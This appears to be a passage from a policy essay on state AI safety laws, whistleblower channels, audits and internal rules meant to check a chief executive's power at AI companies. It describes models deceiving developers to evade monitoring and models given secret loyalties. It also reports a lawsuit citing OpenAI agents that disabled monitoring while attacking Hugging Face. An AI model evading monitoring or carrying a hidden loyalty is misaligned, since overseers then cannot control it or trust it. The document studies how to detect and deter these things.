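| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
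| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

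These laws mostly concern accidents and AI systems that escape control. Critical safety incidents include a loss of control that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that if a person directs a model to carry out a cyberattack, the risk doesn't count as catastrophic under the act, however large the attack. So a chief executive's order to engineers to make the next model secretly loyal would probably not trigger an incident report before the model did any harm. The order might still break the company's own framework, which would be a violation in all three states.

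The officials who receive these reports can't dismiss anyone. LawAI notes that California's Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behavior, and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in unless someone has broken the law. In each state, only the attorney general can sue for the penalties in the table. Anthropic earned roughly $1 million every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026, so the fines alone are unlikely to deter a company of that size.

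The whistleblower rules are more useful for removing a leader. California and Illinois protect employees responsible for handling critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger to the authorities or their managers. Large companies must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reports and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. If a report accuses one of those officers or directors, the company doesn't have to share it with that person. An accusation against the chief executive should therefore reach the other directors, who at some companies can dismiss the chief executive.

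At Anthropic, the trust would have chosen most of those directors. The trustees would have no right under these laws to see the reports, and it would be sensible for the company to give them that right. At Meta and SpaceX, the reports would go to directors who can't remove the leader.

The rules also make an informant harder to fire. Under the California Legislature's act, once employees show that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But a company replacing a whole team with AI might be able to prove that, and it would also have fewer employees left to report anything.

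LawAI identifies other weaknesses in California's rules. The rules leave out contractors, who often do safety testing, and don't make clear which employees are fully protected. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, although employees can also sue for damages. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amended text of the RAISE Act, has no section on whistleblowers. However, New York's general whistleblower law is broader than California's and covers contractors.

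New York and Illinois also require companies to name their major owners. A private company must name everyone who owns at least 5%, but a publicly traded company only has to name those who own at least 50%. Zuckerberg's economic stake in Meta is far below 50%, so a filing that counted only economic ownership would leave him out. A publicly traded AI company's proxy statement is a better source on who controls it.

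The Illinois audit could give directors a source of information that doesn't depend on the chief executive. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* requires that the auditor get all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit and assess the company's internal controls. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the company can't make payment depend on the result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

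However, the company chooses the auditor and can replace it the next year. Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron showed how badly this can go when an auditor wants to keep a client. If the independent directors chose the auditor for a fixed term of several years, the chief executive would have less influence over the report. The auditor also has to check only whether the company follows the act and its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could get a good report.

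Critics also questioned whether anyone could do the audits well. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* quotes the Republican leader in the state Senate, John Curran, who said he saw nothing to stop his neighbor from becoming an auditor. Legislators then added requirements for technical expertise. TechNet, a trade group, still objected that private firms would have to make "highly subjective determinations" about safety. Daniel Didech, who supports the bill, told Capitol News Illinois that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work. TechNet's objection seems fair when auditors must judge whether a safeguard is adequate, but less so when they only check whether a company ran the tests it had promised.

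Disclosure has already helped one official to act. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's admission that agents had disabled monitoring. Bonta wants a court to change the company's practices and make it give up profits, which could cost it much more than the fines in the table. Other companies could also respond to the suit by publishing less, particularly where the law lets them decide what to disclose.

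The state laws may not last. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft federal bill that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. A power to block models would check a leader's decisions more strongly than a duty to report. But a single government would hold that power and could use it to demand favors, and overriding state laws might remove the whistleblower channels that inform directors.

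### Rules for AI systems that replace staff

AI systems may replace people who could have refused an order, so some proposals would have the systems refuse too. The simplest rule is that they should follow the law. Forethought acknowledges that this isn't enough, partly because some dangerous acts, such as giving a model a secret loyalty, may not be illegal. AI systems would also struggle when two people made conflicting claims about what the law required.

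A company's AI systems could easily receive conflicting orders if the directors dismissed a chief executive who insisted that the vote was invalid. The company should decide in advance whose orders the systems will follow. It could, for instance, tell them to keep existing services running but refuse any change to models, passwords or access rights until a court or an agreed third party confirms who is in charge. This would protect the directors' power to remove the chief executive, although a false claim of dismissal could then halt important work.

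Developers can put such rules in a model specification, a document that describes how their AI should behave. Publishing it lets outsiders object to a rule that favors one person. But outsiders can't tell from a published rule whether the model follows it, or whether the company also keeps a version without the restrictions. Researchers routinely retrain models, so it is hard to guarantee that no such version exists.

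Audits for hidden loyalties are meant to detect models that only appear to follow the rules. Forethought wants auditors to examine a model's internal workings and training data, and ideally the training code and its change history. The company could also take a digital fingerprint of the finished model, store copies of the fingerprint in several places, and regularly check that the model still matches. A match shows that nobody has altered the model since training, but it doesn't rule out a hidden loyalty from training.

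These audits give information to people who can act, but they fail if the auditors know much less than the company. An auditor that uses the company's own AI to check its systems could also miss a loyalty that both AIs share. Using a rival developer's models would reduce that risk but would require the company to expose its secrets to a competitor's product.

Forethought also suggests having AI systems alert independent people when someone asks for help with seizing power. These alerts could partly replace the whistleblowers that a company loses through automation. Directors would have to receive them directly, because otherwise the chief executive could see them first and filter them. False alarms would be a problem, since directors who received hundreds of them would soon stop reading the alerts.

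Giving many staff access to the strongest models makes misuse harder to hide, because more people know what the models can do and could notice if one behaved oddly. But it also trains more people to do the current experts' work. This makes the experts easier to replace, so a leader can keep them loyal with smaller rewards, as in the automation forecast. Wide access is still probably worth having, because a leader with exclusive use of the best models would be much more dangerous than one whose supporters accept slightly smaller rewards.

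Wider access also increases the risk of leaks and misuse. A model that can break into other companies' computers is safer with a few defenders than with thousands of employees. Forethought would at first limit such models to people securing critical systems and have several parties monitor how they use them. It would share research models with employees and auditors. Under that arrangement, the chief executive should not be exempt from the limits.

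*Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours, warns that people in authority could remove safeguards that become inconvenient. Internal policies are the easiest to remove. A contract with a government is harder to change because both sides must agree, and a charter is harder to change if amendments need an independent trust's consent.

A company could also make its promises harder to abandon by putting them in the framework that state law requires it to publish. If the framework promised an annual audit for hidden loyalties, the company could be fined for skipping one. The chief executive could still have the promise removed, but the company would have to publish the change and a reason for it within 30 days.
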